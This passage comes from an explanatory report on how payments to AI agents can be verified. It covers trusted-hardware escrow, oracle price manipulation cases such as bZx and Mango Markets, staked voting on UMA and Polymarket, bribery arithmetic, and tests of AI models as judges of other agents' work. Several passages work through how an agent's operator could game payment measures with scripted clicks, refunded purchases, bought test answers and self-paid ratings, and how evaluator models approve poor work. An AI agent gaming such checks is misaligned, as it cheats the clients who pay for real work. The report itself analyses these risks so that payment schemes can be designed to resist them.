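3. The vault checks the incomplete signature and authorizes a payment that depends on the secret.
4. The worker reveals the secret to collect the money. If it goes straight to the blockchain instead, the completed signature allows the vault to work out the secret and decrypt the result.

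Li and colleagues built a prototype and tested it on local copies of the Ethereum and Bitcoin networks. It handled up to 2,875 requests a second, and each took about 0.35 seconds. A simulated delay of 0.2 seconds stood in for the paid service, so the test measured the payment system but not the overhead of running a model in trusted hardware. They estimated the fees for 100 requests on Ethereum at $3.35, compared with $95.02 under x402. The saving would be much smaller on Base, where most x402 payments take place, because 100 payments there cost about 26 cents at the average fee in Ling and colleagues' data.

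The design assumes the hardware is secure, and its threat model excludes side-channel leaks. The prototype uses AMD's trusted hardware, one of the kinds the 2025 attacks broke. A worker that extracted its service's signing key could encrypt a blank page, sign it and collect the payment, because the vault cannot read the result until the worker reveals the secret.

TessPay combines several kinds of evidence in a scheme that Goenka and colleagues call "Verify-then-Pay". The parties specify in advance what evidence the worker must supply, and the client puts the payment in escrow. While the agent works, the system collects notarized records of its instructions, model calls and tool calls, along with a hardware attestation and the signed record of inputs and outputs. Validators then vote on whether the evidence is valid. If they accept it, the system records a fingerprint of all the evidence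 on a blockchain and the escrow pays the worker. Otherwise the client gets a refund.

TessPay's checks depend on the size of the payment. Below 10 dollars, a simple receipt may be enough. Between 10 and 1,000 dollars, every job needs a notarized session, and larger payments also need several notaries or a hardware attestation. TessPay is still a proposal, and Goenka and colleagues reason through four possible attacks but report no measurements. Although much of the evidence is cryptographic, the client still has to trust a large enough majority of the validators to control their vote, as well as the component that holds the keys to the escrowed money.

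### Execution and fulfilment

The Sudoku sale worked without a judge because the rules of the puzzle were the acceptance condition. Most proofs about AI agents' work instead show that a certain program ran. *SoK* points out that a proof of execution doesn't establish that the work meets the agreed terms unless the statement it proves includes those terms.

For some tasks, a program can check the result regardless of how the worker produced it. To verify that a sorted list contains the client's items in order, the program compares each item with the next and counts the items in the supplied and returned lists. To check a document's hash, the digital fingerprint that a fixed formula produces, it applies the formula again. *SoK* ran hashing tasks through the escrow program of ERC-8183. The escrow paid for all 12 incorrect submissions when approval came from whoever controlled a designated account,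 and for none when a program checked the hash.

The supplier list has no such test. The worker can prove that a certain model processed all 200 contracts with certain instructions, and that the list contains exactly the contracts for which the model answered yes. If the model misread contract 117, the list is wrong even though the proof is valid. Goenka and colleagues leave checking the quality of an agent's output to future work.

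The client and worker could close the gap by changing what they agree on. If the client orders the output of a specific model run on specific instructions, running the model is the whole job, so a proof of execution also proves fulfilment. The client then bears the risk of the model's mistakes, which is reasonable if it only wants to rent computing power. But a client that hired the worker because it didn't know which model or instructions to use would have to choose them itself, which is the part of the job it most wanted to delegate.

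## Price feeds and how they have been manipulated

A client that doesn't want to choose the model or write the instructions can pay according to a public number that good work should affect. Market prices are the best-studied example, because smart contracts that lend money or settle bets have depended on them for years. Nobody has to judge the work, because the contract applies the agreed terms to the price and sends the money. When it pays the wrong party, the fault is usually in the price it received or in how the terms use that price.

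### How a price reaches a smart contract

A smart contract can't look up a price itself. Every computer that maintains the blockchain runs the contract and must get the same result, but a website could show each of them a different price. Someone therefore has to write the price to the blockchain. The blockchain guarantees that the contract applies its rules to that price but can't guarantee that the price is right, which is known as the oracle problem.

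A price starts at a trading venue. A reporter copies it, signs it and sends it on. If there are several reporters, an aggregation rule combines their figures, often by taking the median, and the contract acts on the result. Any of these stages can fail. One large trade can distort the price on a small venue, a thief can take over a reporter's systems, the rule can give one venue too much weight, and the contract can accept a forged message.

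Some contracts take the price from an automated market maker instead of from reporters. This is a pool of two assets on the same blockchain that anyone can trade with according to a formula. Using the pool's price prevents false reports, but anyone with enough money can change that price by trading with the pool.

### A true price that someone has moved

Suppose a constant-product pool holds 1,000 tokens and 1,000,000 dollars. The number of tokens times the number of dollars must stay the same after each trade, here at one billion. The price of a token is the dollars divided by the tokens, or 1,000 dollars. If someone buys tokens with 1,000,000 dollars, the pool then holds 2,000,000 dollars, so it must hold 500 tokens. The buyer has received 500 tokens at an average of 2,000 dollars each, and the price is now 4,000 dollars.

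That price is roughly accurate for a small sale, since anyone who sold one token to the pool at that moment would get about 3,992 dollars. But someone who sold 1,000 tokens would get only 1,333,333 dollars, while a contract that multiplied 1,000 tokens by the current price would value them at 4 million dollars.

The cost of moving the price depends on who trades next. If the buyer can sell the tokens back immediately, it loses only the trading fees. If other traders act first, they sell tokens to the pool until the price returns to 1,000 dollars, and the buyer is left with 500 tokens worth 500,000 dollars, for which it paid 1,000,000. The table's third column includes a 0.3 percent fee on each trade, and the last column ignores fees.

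| Price rises to | Money needed | Loss if the buyer sells back at once | Loss if others trade first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,210 | 100,000 | 545 | 9,100 |
| 2,000 | 414,000 | 1,760 | 121,000 |
| 4,000 | 1,000,000 | 3,000 | 500,000 |

Suppose a lending contract uses this price and lends up to 75 percent of the collateral's value. At a price of 4,000, it lends 3,000 dollars against a token worth 1,000. A borrower that never repays gains 2,000 dollars on each token it deposits. Depositing two tokens is enough to cover the loss if the borrower can reverse its trade at once, and depositing 250 is enough even if it can't.

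The borrower doesn't need a million dollars of its own either, because it can use a flash loan, which is taken out and repaid within a single blockchain transaction. If the borrower fails to repay, the blockchain cancels the whole transaction, so the lender takes almost no risk and can offer very large sums to strangers. *SoK: Decentralized Finance (DeFi)*, a 2021 survey of financial services run by smart contracts, concludes that such contracts should never rely on a pool's current price, because moving it costs almost nothing. It adds that a price taken over a longer period is safer, but how much safer depends on how much trading the market can absorb.

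### Losses from real trades

bZx, a lending platform, valued collateral using prices from two trading systems, Uniswap and Kyber. *Attacking the DeFi Ecosystem with Flash Loans for Fun and Profit* (2020) reconstructs what happened on 18 February 2020. A trader took a flash loan of 7,500 ether, worth about 2.1 million dollars, and used part of it to raise the price of sUSD, a token meant to be worth one dollar. The price rose from about $1.05 to more than $2.60 on both systems. The trader then borrowed ether from bZx against sUSD at the inflated price and kept it. The profit was 2,381 ether, or about $674,000, and the transaction fee was $119. With better-chosen amounts, the trader could have made 1.1 million dollars.

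bZx's lenders bore the loss. Using two sources did not protect them, because the trader could move both within one transaction, though the price on other platforms had not changed. A flash loan had also featured in an attack on bZx a few days earlier, but Quantstamp's *10 Quick and Dirty Facts about the bZx Hacks* explains that the earlier attack did not involve an oracle. After the second, bZx's co-founder blamed weaknesses in its oracle system and said the platform was working on a new design, according to The Block's *bZx outlines changes in development framework after DeFi lending protocol exploits*.

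Borrowers at Compound, another lending platform, lost collateral because of a price distortion that may have been accidental. On 26 November 2020, dai, another token meant to be worth a dollar, briefly rose by 30 percent on Coinbase Pro, the exchange from which Compound took its price. Someone who had borrowed 1,000 dai now appeared to owe 1,300 dollars. If that was more than the collateral could support, Compound allowed anyone to repay part of the debt and take some of the collateral at a discount, a process called liquidation. The Block's *DAI price increase led to a massive $88 million worth of liquidations* (2020) reported that 124 users had a total of 88.4 million dollars of collateral liquidated. Compound's previous one-day record for liquidations was 6.3 million dollars.

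The borrowers lost much less than 88.4 million dollars, because liquidation also reduced their debts. In the largest case, according to the news site Bitpush, liquidators repaid 46.2 million dai of one user's debt and took 49.8 million dai, a difference of 3.6 million.

Compound had a safeguard that, according to Bitpush, compared the Coinbase price with an average from Uniswap and allowed a difference of 20 percent. But dai had risen on Uniswap too, so the $1.23 price that Compound briefly received would pass the check once the average reached about $1.03. Slides published by the Bank for International Settlements note that dai rose only on Coinbase and Uniswap, and leave open whether someone manipulated it. *An Empirical Study of DeFi Liquidations* (2021) calls the price "irregular", but Compound's founder said some users thought the system had worked flawlessly. The contract used the correct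 price if borrowers had agreed to "the price on Coinbase", but not if they had agreed to "what a dai is worth".

Mango Markets lost far more in October 2022. The platform let users borrow against their trading positions, including bets on the price of its own token, MNGO. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) summarizes the court's account. Avraham Eisenberg opened two accounts with opposite bets on MNGO, then bought large amounts of the token on three other platforms. The purchases raised the value of one bet, and he borrowed against it. When he sold the tokens, the other bet gained value, and he borrowed against that too. He took more than 100 million dollars, nearly everything on the platform. Four days later he publicly called it a "highly profitable trading strategy" and said it was legal.

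A New York jury convicted Eisenberg in 2024 of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. In May 2025 the judge overturned all three verdicts. He agreed that Eisenberg had manipulated the price, but threw out the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had not shown that the crimes occurred in New York. He acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because Mango had no rule against manipulation and no stated duty to repay, and Eisenberg had told no lie. The judge wrote that "the platform automatically measured the actual value of his collateral".

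DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* describes the government's reply, filed on 22 December 2025. Prosecutors argue that "borrow" implies an intention to repay, and that Mango's user guide required borrowers to pay interest and keep their accounts above a minimum level of health. They also point out that people controlled the program and could pause it, as they did after Eisenberg's trades. The May 2025 ruling is a reason to explicitly prohibit manipulation in any contract whose payout depends on a price, because a court might enforce that term even though the program can't.

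### Losses from false reports

In July 2026 an attacker took $23.75 million from the trading platform Ostium without having to move any market. SC Media's *Ostium trading platform loses $23.75 million in off-chain exploit* (2026) reports that the attacker broke into the systems that supplied Ostium's prices and passed off false price reports as valid. The attacker rapidly opened and closed large positions at those prices, making artificial profits at the expense of the fund that takes the other side of users' trades. Traders' own deposits were in separate contracts and were not directly affected. Ostium paused trading and promised an investigation.

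White's *Hydration exploited for $2.23 million* describes a smaller case in which an attacker forged a price update. The lending program then valued a small deposit at billions of dollars and let the attacker borrow against it. Hydration paused its network and offered to let the attacker keep 10 percent of the money in exchange for returning the rest.

The amount of trading in the market made no difference in either case. The attacker had to get a false report accepted, and the cost of doing that doesn't rise with the size of the market.

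Manipulation of price feeds may now account for a smaller share of flash-loan losses. Chowdhary (2026) reports in *Flash loan attackers shift to logic exploits, study finds* that attackers using flash loans have moved from manipulating oracles to exploiting errors in contract logic, which now cause 55 percent of flash-loan losses. That figure leaves out manipulation by traders using their own money, so it doesn't show whether feeds have become safer overall.

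### What the defences cost

One defence is to average the price over time. The pool multiplies each price by the number of seconds it lasted and keeps a running total. To get the average for a period, the contract subtracts the total at the start from the total at the end and divides by the length of the period. If a buyer holds the price at 4,000 for 12 seconds, about the time between blocks on Ethereum, a half-hour average rises only from 1,000 to 1,020.

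An ordinary average still responds to extreme values. To raise it to 4,000 within those 12 seconds, the buyer would have to push the pool's price to 451,000. This would take about 20 million dollars, and the buyer would lose nearly all of it if other traders sold to the pool first. But if the buyer could prevent them from trading, it would lose only a few thousand dollars in fees. *ACon²* (2022) cites research showing that manipulators can reduce their costs by colluding with miners, the operators who decide which transactions go into a block. The paper also attributes a loss at the lending platform Inverse Finance to a short averaging period.

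Averaging the price over a longer period makes it harder to manipulate but slower to reflect a real change. Suppose the price falls from 1,000 dollars to 500 and stays there. Ten minutes later, the half-hour average is still 833, so a contract that lends 75 percent of the average will lend 625 dollars against a token worth 500. A borrower can profit from this without manipulating the price. *Ormer* (2024) proposes a different way to process recent prices and reports 49.3 percent less delay than a time average, with 15.3 percent less error.

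Another defence is to take the median of several sources. If five venues report 998, 999, 1,000, 1,001 and 4,000 dollars, the average is about 1,600 but the median is 1,000. An attacker has to move at least three of the five prices to move the median far. In the Compound case, a median of five exchanges would have stayed near one dollar if the other three had been unaffected. The sources have to be independent, though, since five reporters that all copy Coinbase will repeat the same error. Eisenberg also showed that one trader can buy on three platforms at once.

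Good price sources are scarcest for the assets that are easiest to manipulate. Chainlink, a network of operators who report prices to smart contracts, had no feed for the minor token involved in the Inverse Finance attack. *ACon²* explains that such tokens are unattractive to the operators.

A contract can also reject sudden price movements. *A Lifecycle-Oriented Detection and Defense Framework for Price Manipulation Attacks in DeFi* (2026) tested a rule that suspends the feed when the current price differs too much from a time average. In the unprotected pool, a trade of 50 ether cut the reported price of ether by 55.56 percent, to 888.89 dollars. The constant-product formula implies that the pool held only 100 ether before the trade. The rule blocked the attack and added little computation.

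Suspending the feed causes problems when the price has really moved. If ether loses a fifth of its value in ten minutes, a contract with a 10 percent limit stops receiving prices just when lenders most need to sell collateral. It can use the old price, which is now too high, or stop paying anyone. Someone who would lose money at an accurate price may trigger the suspension on purpose. A person could decide which movements are real, but then the contract depends on that person's judgment and honesty.

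### Paying less than it costs to move the measure

All these defences make manipulation more expensive, but a payment is safe from a self-interested manipulator only if it is smaller than the cost of moving the measure it depends on. *Vault as a credit instrument* (2026) credits Angeris and Chitra (2020) with formal conditions of this kind for price feeds, based on how much trading a market can absorb and how much it costs to move the price.

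Manipulating a measure can be profitable if it costs less than the total payment from every contract that uses the measure. Ten contracts that each pay 100,000 dollars if the token reaches 4,000 are unsafe even if moving the price that far costs 500,000 dollars, because one purchase triggers them all. The writer of one contract may not know about the other nine. The cost to consider is that of the cheapest method, which may be bribing a reporter, stealing a key or, where token holders vote on the answer, buying votes. This cost can also fall after the parties sign, for example if investors withdraw their money from the pool.

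Even a small price manipulation can be profitable. In the example pool, raising the price by 1 percent costs only about 40 dollars. If a contract pays its holder the price of 100 tokens, that increase earns the holder an extra 1,000 dollars. If another contract pays 100,000 dollars once the price reaches 1,000, and the price is already 990, the same 40 dollars triggers the full payment. A fixed threshold is therefore least safe when the unmanipulated result is just below it.

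Measures of an AI agent's work, such as clicks and ratings, are often cheaper to manipulate than prices. When a market price is too high, traders profit by selling, so a manipulator has to keep buying from them to hold it up. Hardly anyone makes money by correcting a false click or rating, so a figure that a worker has inflated tends to stay inflated.

Suppose a client pays a marketing agent 2 cents for each visitor who clicks a link. If the agent's operator can generate clicks by script for a tenth of a cent, it makes 1.9 cents on each one. A cap on the total limits the client's loss, but fake clicks stay profitable until the cap is reached. The client could instead pay 5 dollars for each 50-dollar sale. If the operator can buy the product, collect the commission and return the product for a full refund, the fake sale costs it almost nothing, like buying tokens and selling them straight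 back to the pool. If it can't return the product and can resell it for only 40 dollars, it loses 10 dollars to earn 5. The client should therefore wait until the refund period has ended before paying the commission.

An operator may have to pay the main cost of cheating on a test only once. If the answers to a fixed test cost 500 dollars, buying them to earn a 10-dollar bonus loses money on a single job but breaks even after 50. Using new questions for each job makes the operator pay again. A pass mark has the same weakness as a price threshold, since an agent that honestly scores 79 percent needs only a little help to reach 80. Even a test that is expensive to cheat on measures only part of the work.

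Ratings can be even cheaper to manipulate. In the ERC-8004 registries, faking a good reputation typically costs no more than a few cents, so a 10-dollar bonus for having one is unsafe. Taking the median rating doesn't help when one operator can create most of the raters. A marketplace could accept ratings only from paying customers, but an operator can pay itself. If the marketplace keeps a 5 percent fee, each fake 10-dollar job costs the operator 50 cents, so 20 good ratings cost 10 dollars. That is enough to protect a one-time bonus of 8 dollars, but not an 8-dollar bonus on every later job that the ratings help the worker win.

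## Deciding disputed facts by staked vote

Some smart contracts use a vote to decide facts that can't be read from a market price, such as whether two governments have reached an agreement or whether a list of renewal clauses is complete. The voters stake money and can lose some of it by voting for the losing answer. Much of the evidence on how this works comes from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events such as elections and ceasefires.

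A bettor on Polymarket buys Yes or No shares in a question. Once the question has an official answer, winning shares pay $1 each and losing shares pay nothing. A price feed settles bets on short-term price movements. For other questions, Polymarket relies on UMA, a separate system that uses deposits, challenges and, as a last resort, a vote by the holders of its token.

### From proposal to vote

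UMA runs an optimistic oracle, which accepts a claim backed by a bond unless someone challenges it in time. The rules that Polymarket published as of late November 2026 set out four steps:

1. A proposer submits an answer and posts a bond, typically 750 dollars.
2. For two hours, anyone can dispute the answer by posting an equal bond. If nobody does, the answer stands, and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward.
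3. A dispute resets the process. Someone makes a new proposal, and another challenge window opens.
4. If someone disputes the new proposal too, UMA's token holders decide. They can read evidence and arguments on a public forum for 24 to 48 hours, and then vote over about 48 hours.

A disputed question takes four to six days to resolve, and a proposer who answers wrongly or too early loses the whole bond. According to EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* (2026), a market on whether wallets attributed to Bitcoin's unidentified creator would become active was in final review on 6 December 2026, after challengers disputed two Yes proposals.

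Token holders stake their tokens to vote, and each vote counts in proportion to its stake. They submit sealed votes and reveal them afterwards. An answer needs 65 percent to win. According to Polymarket Guide's *Accusations from the "Yes" Side*, part of a community manual, voters on the winning side earn rewards, while those on the losing side automatically lose 0.1 percent of their stake, a form of slashing.

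Most Polymarket markets now accept proposed answers only from a list of approved addresses, according to Polymarket Guide's *Whitelist*, although Polymarket's published rules allow anyone to propose one. Polymarket has been able to limit proposals this way since September 2025, but anyone can still dispute an answer. Risk Labs, the organization that develops UMA, manages the list. To qualify under UMA's *Default Proposer Whitelist*, an address needs at least five proposals in the past six months, with more than 95 percent of them accurate, so an address with 20 proposals or fewer cannot have made a mistake. Newcomers have to build a record on the markets without a list.

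UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) reports that in the first month, wrong proposals fell by 59 percent and disputes by 68 percent compared with August. Comparing two single months gives only weak evidence, but the effect is plausible because many disputes come from haste. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) classified 3,323 UMA votes and found that 54 percent ended with the verdict "too early". Disputes have since become more common. Token holders settled 230 Polymarket contracts in April 2026, up from 79 six months earlier, according to Outlook Money's *How Nine Crypto Wallets Influence Billion-Dollar Polymarket Disputes*.

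UMA has also written a new contract for the second version of Polymarket. OpenZeppelin's *UMA OOReporter Audit* (2026) examined this contract in July. Trusted operators open each question, choose the bond and the challenge window, and finalize the result. The contract does not limit how long a question can stay open. The auditors also mention that a Polymarket administrator or arbitrator can settle a market directly. Users would therefore have to trust several people they did not choose, even with a public vote as the last resort.

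The bond alone deters little. Suppose a false Yes would earn its proposer 100,000 dollars, and a challenge would always defeat it. Proposing it is profitable on average if the chance that nobody objects within two hours is more than about 0.75%. The system depends much more on the people who hold No shares. Their shares become worthless if the false answer stands, so they have a reason to watch for it and challenge it.

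### Voting with the expected majority

UMA's contract can't compare votes with the truth, so it rewards voters for agreeing with the result. Each voter therefore has to predict what the others will answer. When the facts are clear, the truth is the easiest answer for everyone to expect without discussing it, which game theorists call a Schelling point. If everyone else will vote for the truth, each voter does best by voting for it too.

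The same reasoning can sustain a false answer. Suppose someone has staked 10,000 dollars and will lose 10 dollars by ending up in the minority. If they think a false Yes has a 70 percent chance of winning, their expected penalty is 3 dollars for voting Yes and 7 dollars for voting No. A survey of blockchain prediction markets, also titled *SoK*, compares this to a Keynesian beauty contest, in which judges try to pick the face that the other judges will pick.

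The penalty is also too small to justify much reading. A voter with 1,000 dollars staked loses 1 dollar by being wrong, which is the value of five minutes' work at 12 dollars an hour. Copying a large holder who seems well informed can be cheaper than doing the reading.

A few holders have most of the votes. In a 2025 count, the prediction-market survey found that five wallets held 45.6 percent of UMA's votes and 13 held more than 65 percent, enough to decide any question. These figures may understate the concentration, because one person can own several wallets.

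Some voters also bet on the questions they decide. A Wall Street Journal analysis linked at least 60 percent of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts, according to *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026). In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had a financial stake in the outcome. That doesn't prove that any of them voted dishonestly, and a small holder with a bet can't decide the result alone. But in June 2026, when a 345-million-dollar market on peace between the United States and Iran was in dispute, nine token holders had half the voting power, according to *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026). *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) describes a lawsuit a month later, which alleged that Polymarket's way of settling questions was open to manipulation.

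### The Ukraine mineral deal

In March 2025 Polymarket had a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with US President Donald Trump before April. People traded about $7 million on it. The press reported that a deal was being prepared, but the two sides had not agreed to one. According to Malwa, in *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves*, the price of a Yes share still rose from 9 cents to $1 between 24 and 25 March. Someone had proposed Yes, challengers disputed it, and UMA's token holders voted for Yes.

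Anyone who had bought Yes shares at 9 cents received about 11 times their money, while people who held No shares, and were right, lost their whole stake. Polymarket had published a clarification that resolving the market to Yes was premature because there was no agreement. It admitted that the result contradicted this clarification and its users' expectations, and called the situation unprecedented. But it insisted that "this wasn't a market failure" and refused to give refunds (Web3 Is Going Just Great, *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*).

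Many users blamed one large token holder. According to the journalist Colin Wu, quoted by ForkLog, Polymarket's team said this holder had used three accounts to cast 5 million tokens, or 25 percent of the votes. Wu called it a profitable attack, but cryptonewz (2025) reported that none of the participants seemed to have made a large profit. UMA's supporters denied that there had been an attack and said the oracle had worked as intended.

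The voting rule is a reason to doubt that one person caused the result. Yes needed 65 percent of the votes, so other people must have supplied at least 40 percent. Some may have been working with the large holder. Others may have copied the side they expected to win, or voted without checking whether there was an agreement. The lack of an obvious profit also makes manipulation less likely, but a manipulator could have bet through accounts that nobody has linked to the vote. Careless voting or copying probably explains at least part of the result.

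Manipulation and copying need different remedies. A larger penalty for voting with the minority would not affect a manipulator who wins, and it would give everyone else a stronger reason to follow the expected majority. Voters would be more careful if they could lose money for supporting a false answer even when it won.

### A bribe that may cost nothing

Someone without enough tokens can try to buy votes for a false answer. In 2015 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, described a bribe that costs the briber nothing if the false answer wins. Suppose each voter earns 10 dollars for voting with the majority and nothing otherwise. The briber promises to pay 11 dollars to anyone who votes for the false answer, but only if the true answer wins.

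| A voter's choice | Earnings if the true answer wins | Earnings if the false answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| Vote for the true answer | 10 | 0 |
| Vote for the false answer | 11, from the briber | 10 |

Voting for the false answer pays more, however the others vote. If everyone therefore votes for it, the false answer wins and the briber owes nothing. The briber still needs enough money to make the promise believable, because a failed attempt could mean paying everyone who voted for the false answer. A smart contract could hold that money and pay it out automatically. Sealed ballots don't prevent this if voters later reveal them, because the contract can then check how each person voted.

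Honest people may refuse the bribe, and large holders may refuse because a scandal would lower the value of their tokens. Small holders have less reason to refuse, since one small vote hardly affects the result. The bribe works on them because their reward depends only on which side wins. If voters for the false answer expected to lose more than 10 dollars in a later review, whichever side won, the promised bribe alone would no longer persuade them.

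### How much stake a vote needs

Liu and colleagues designed a voting system with this kind of later review. The token holders' vote settles the market, but the stake behind the winning answer stays locked for a period, set at 48 hours in their main calculations. During that time anyone can post a bond and appeal to a trusted reviewer. If the reviewer finds that the answer was wrong, the original payout stands, but the people who voted for that answer lose their stake, which compensates those who lost money.

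Suppose a false result would earn the attackers G dollars, an answer needs a share α of the votes, and voters have committed a total stake of W. The attackers must control at least αW to win, and they lose that stake after the review. The attack is unprofitable if αW is at least G, which means:

W ≥ G/α

If attackers would gain $2 million by winning the vote and need 65 percent of the stake to win, voters must stake about $3.1 million in total. A total stake of $2 million would be too small, because attackers could win with $1.3 million of it, which is less than they would gain.

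The calculation is harder when voters use the same stake to back several markets, because they can lose it only once. For example, a voter with 1 million dollars could back either of two markets that each need 600,000 dollars, but not both. Liu and colleagues divide each market's required stake among its voters in proportion to what each has committed to it. Their system lets a group of markets proceed only if each has enough stake and no voter's shares add up to more than that voter can lose. They prove that no group of voters can then profit by falsifying any combination of those markets.

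UMA offers much weaker protection, because a majority that votes for a false answer pays no penalty. Attackers might still be deterred because a scandal could lower the value of their tokens. But if they hold 2 million dollars' worth and the price falls by a fifth, they lose 400,000 dollars, so an attack that gains 500,000 dollars is still profitable. According to the prediction-market survey, the fall in price would also make the next attack cheaper.

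Liu and colleagues applied their condition to 3,029 disputed Polymarket markets, using the value of all open bets as an attacker's possible gain. In 24 of them, UMA's voters did not have enough stake to make an attack unprofitable, even if attackers lost everything they staked.

They also estimated what it would cost to attract enough voters to the other markets. The table gives the reward that would be enough for 99 percent of these markets.

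| Average cost for one voter to check the answer | Reward needed |
|---|---|
| 0.20 dollars, with help from AI | about 20 dollars |
| 1 dollar, for about 5 minutes of human work | about 120 dollars |
| 4 dollars, for about 20 minutes of human work | about 480 dollars |

A single forfeited 750-dollar bond would cover any of these rewards. The rewards were simulated from assumed checking costs and UMA's actual distribution of stakes. They are low partly because one or a few large holders can often supply all the stake a market needs. The system therefore allows concentrated voting but makes it expensive for the large holders to vote for a false answer.

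The security proof assumes that someone appeals every false result in time and that the reviewer always judges correctly. If attackers lost their stake only half the time, the 2-million-dollar example would need about 6.2 million dollars of stake. A perfectly reliable reviewer could also decide every dispute directly, so the vote mainly saves the reviewer from routine cases such as premature proposals. The design doesn't cover questions without a clear right answer, such as whether an outfit worn by Ukraine's president was a suit, which determined the outcome of one market.

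A similar condition applies to a panel of evaluators who approve an agent's work. The agent-commerce survey *SoK* considers a job that needs t approvals, where each evaluator posts a separate bond b and loses it with probability q after a false approval. A self-interested evaluator will accept a bribe only if it covers the expected loss, qb. Buying enough approvals therefore costs at least tqb, and bribery is unprofitable for an attacker who would gain g if:

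b > g/(tq)

If a job needs three approvals and a false approval would gain the attacker 1,000 dollars, each bond must exceed about 667 dollars when false approvals are penalized half the time, and about 3,333 dollars when they are penalized only a tenth of the time. The formula assumes that attackers don't get forfeited bonds back, and that evaluators who approve bad work can lose their bonds even if the panel rejects it.

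The survey warns that for subjective work there may be no evidence that could justify a penalty. The probability q is then zero, so no bond is large enough. Honest evaluators, like honest workers, need extra pay to cover mistaken penalties. If each of three evaluators wrongly loses a 667-dollar bond on 1 percent of jobs, the extra pay is about 20 dollars per job in total.

### Random juries

Kleros, a blockchain arbitration service, draws a small jury for each dispute instead of asking every token holder to vote. A person's chance of selection depends on the size of their stake, so dividing the stake among many identities gains nothing, as the agent-commerce survey notes. Jurors who vote with the majority earn money, and the others lose part of their stake. The losing party can pay to appeal to a larger jury.

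The table shows how often the holders of a given share of the stake would get a simple majority on a random jury.

| Share of the stake | Jury of 3 | Jury of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 16% | 2% |
| 45.6% | 43% | 36% |

A random jury with appeals protects well against one large holder, such as the one in the mineral-deal vote, but much less well against a few holders who act together and own nearly half the stake. Like UMA's voters, jurors who earn money by agreeing with one another have a reason to copy the expected majority, and a conditional bribe can work on them too.

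According to the prediction-market survey, deployed systems like UMA's and Kleros have settled billions of dollars. This is evidence that people are willing to use them, but it doesn't show how often they reach the right answer. When the vote defines the official result, someone else has to check the facts to measure accuracy. Kalshi, a competing prediction market, decides outcomes itself. Nobody can win a bet there by buying voting tokens, but bettors have to trust the company, and it has to examine every market.

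### Whether agents could use a vote for small jobs

A 750-dollar bond is 75 times the price of the supplier list. The parties could agree on a smaller bond, but that would not reduce the cost of judging the work. Three jurors who each spent 20 minutes on the list at 12 dollars an hour would cost 12 dollars in total, more than the job pays. AI-assisted checks at 20 cents each would reduce this to 60 cents, but the verdict would then depend largely on how well the AI models judged the work. A dispute lasting four to six days is also a long wait for an agent that needs the money to pay for its next job.

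Even rare disputes could overwhelm the voters. If one in 10,000 of the x402 payments that Jin and colleagues counted over 30 days had led to a vote, there would have been 1,164 votes in that time. Polymarket had logged roughly that many disputed markets in 2026 by the time of a dispute over a company's bitcoin sale, according to The Defiant's *$85M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale Puts UMA's Token-Voting Oracle* (2026).

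Voters on Polymarket can usually rely on public evidence, but the supplier contracts are confidential. To let token holders judge the list, the client would have to show its contracts to anonymous strangers, some of whom might work for its competitors. A small jury would reduce the exposure but not eliminate it. Fewer people would also be watching for false claims, because only the client has a reason to challenge one, whereas on Polymarket everyone who has bet on the right answer does. The client also hired the worker to avoid reading the contracts itself.

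Voting is more practical for expensive jobs with public evidence, or for many small jobs that the parties settle together. Suppose a client and an operator combine 1,000 ten-dollar jobs into one $10,000 settlement. If they disagreed about the quality of the work, three jurors could each check the same ten randomly chosen jobs. At $4 per check, this would cost $120, or 1.2 percent of the settlement.

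## AI models as judges of other agents' work

Three human jurors would cost more than the supplier list is worth, but an AI model can judge work for a few cents or less. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) puts the cost at about half a cent per question for an AI system that UMA built to answer its questions. A model also works in seconds and can assess open-ended work that no fixed program can test, such as a market report or a legal summary.

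The client gives the evaluator the task, the acceptance condition and the output. It may add the worker's report or a full record of the worker's steps, and it can let the evaluator open files and websites itself. These inputs limit which errors the evaluator can find. For example, an evaluator that sees only a list of renewing contracts can notice a missing column or a strange entry, but it can't tell that a contract was left out without seeing the contracts themselves.

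### How 14 models judged 120 answers

Sun and colleagues tested AI evaluators in the agent-commerce survey *SoK*. They selected 120 answers to different requests, 24 at each rating, from a public collection in which people had rated each answer's helpfulness from 0 to 4. They counted the 48 rated 3 or 4 as good and the other 72 as poor. They gave fourteen models, eight run locally and six through commercial services, each request, its answer and a scoring guide, but not the human rating. They counted a model's score of 3 or more as approval.

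The table shows four models from the Qwen family. The last two columns use the bonus formula from the supplier job, where skimming saves the worker $4. Both columns are calculated on the assumption that a careful worker always produces a good answer and a skimmer always produces a poor one.

| Evaluator | Poor answers approved (of 72) | Good answers not approved (of 48) | Bonus needed | Client's expected payment for good work |
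|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 57 | 4 | $32.00 | $29.33 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 28 | 17 | $15.57 | $10.05 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 19 | 19 | $11.76 | $7.10 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 16 | 25 | $15.57 | $7.46 |

The largest of the three Qwen3.5 models approved a third as many poor answers as the smallest, but rejected nearly five times as many good ones. Qwen3.6 Plus approved the fewest poor answers but rejected more than half of the good ones. A client that looked only at approvals of poor work would choose Qwen3.6 Plus, but it would pay a smaller bonus and slightly less overall with the 9B model.

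These rates would differ for another mix of work. Real deliveries probably don't divide evenly among five levels of quality, and a general rating of helpfulness is vaguer than a good acceptance condition. Some of the apparent errors also involve answers that people rated 2 or 3, which other raters might have scored differently.

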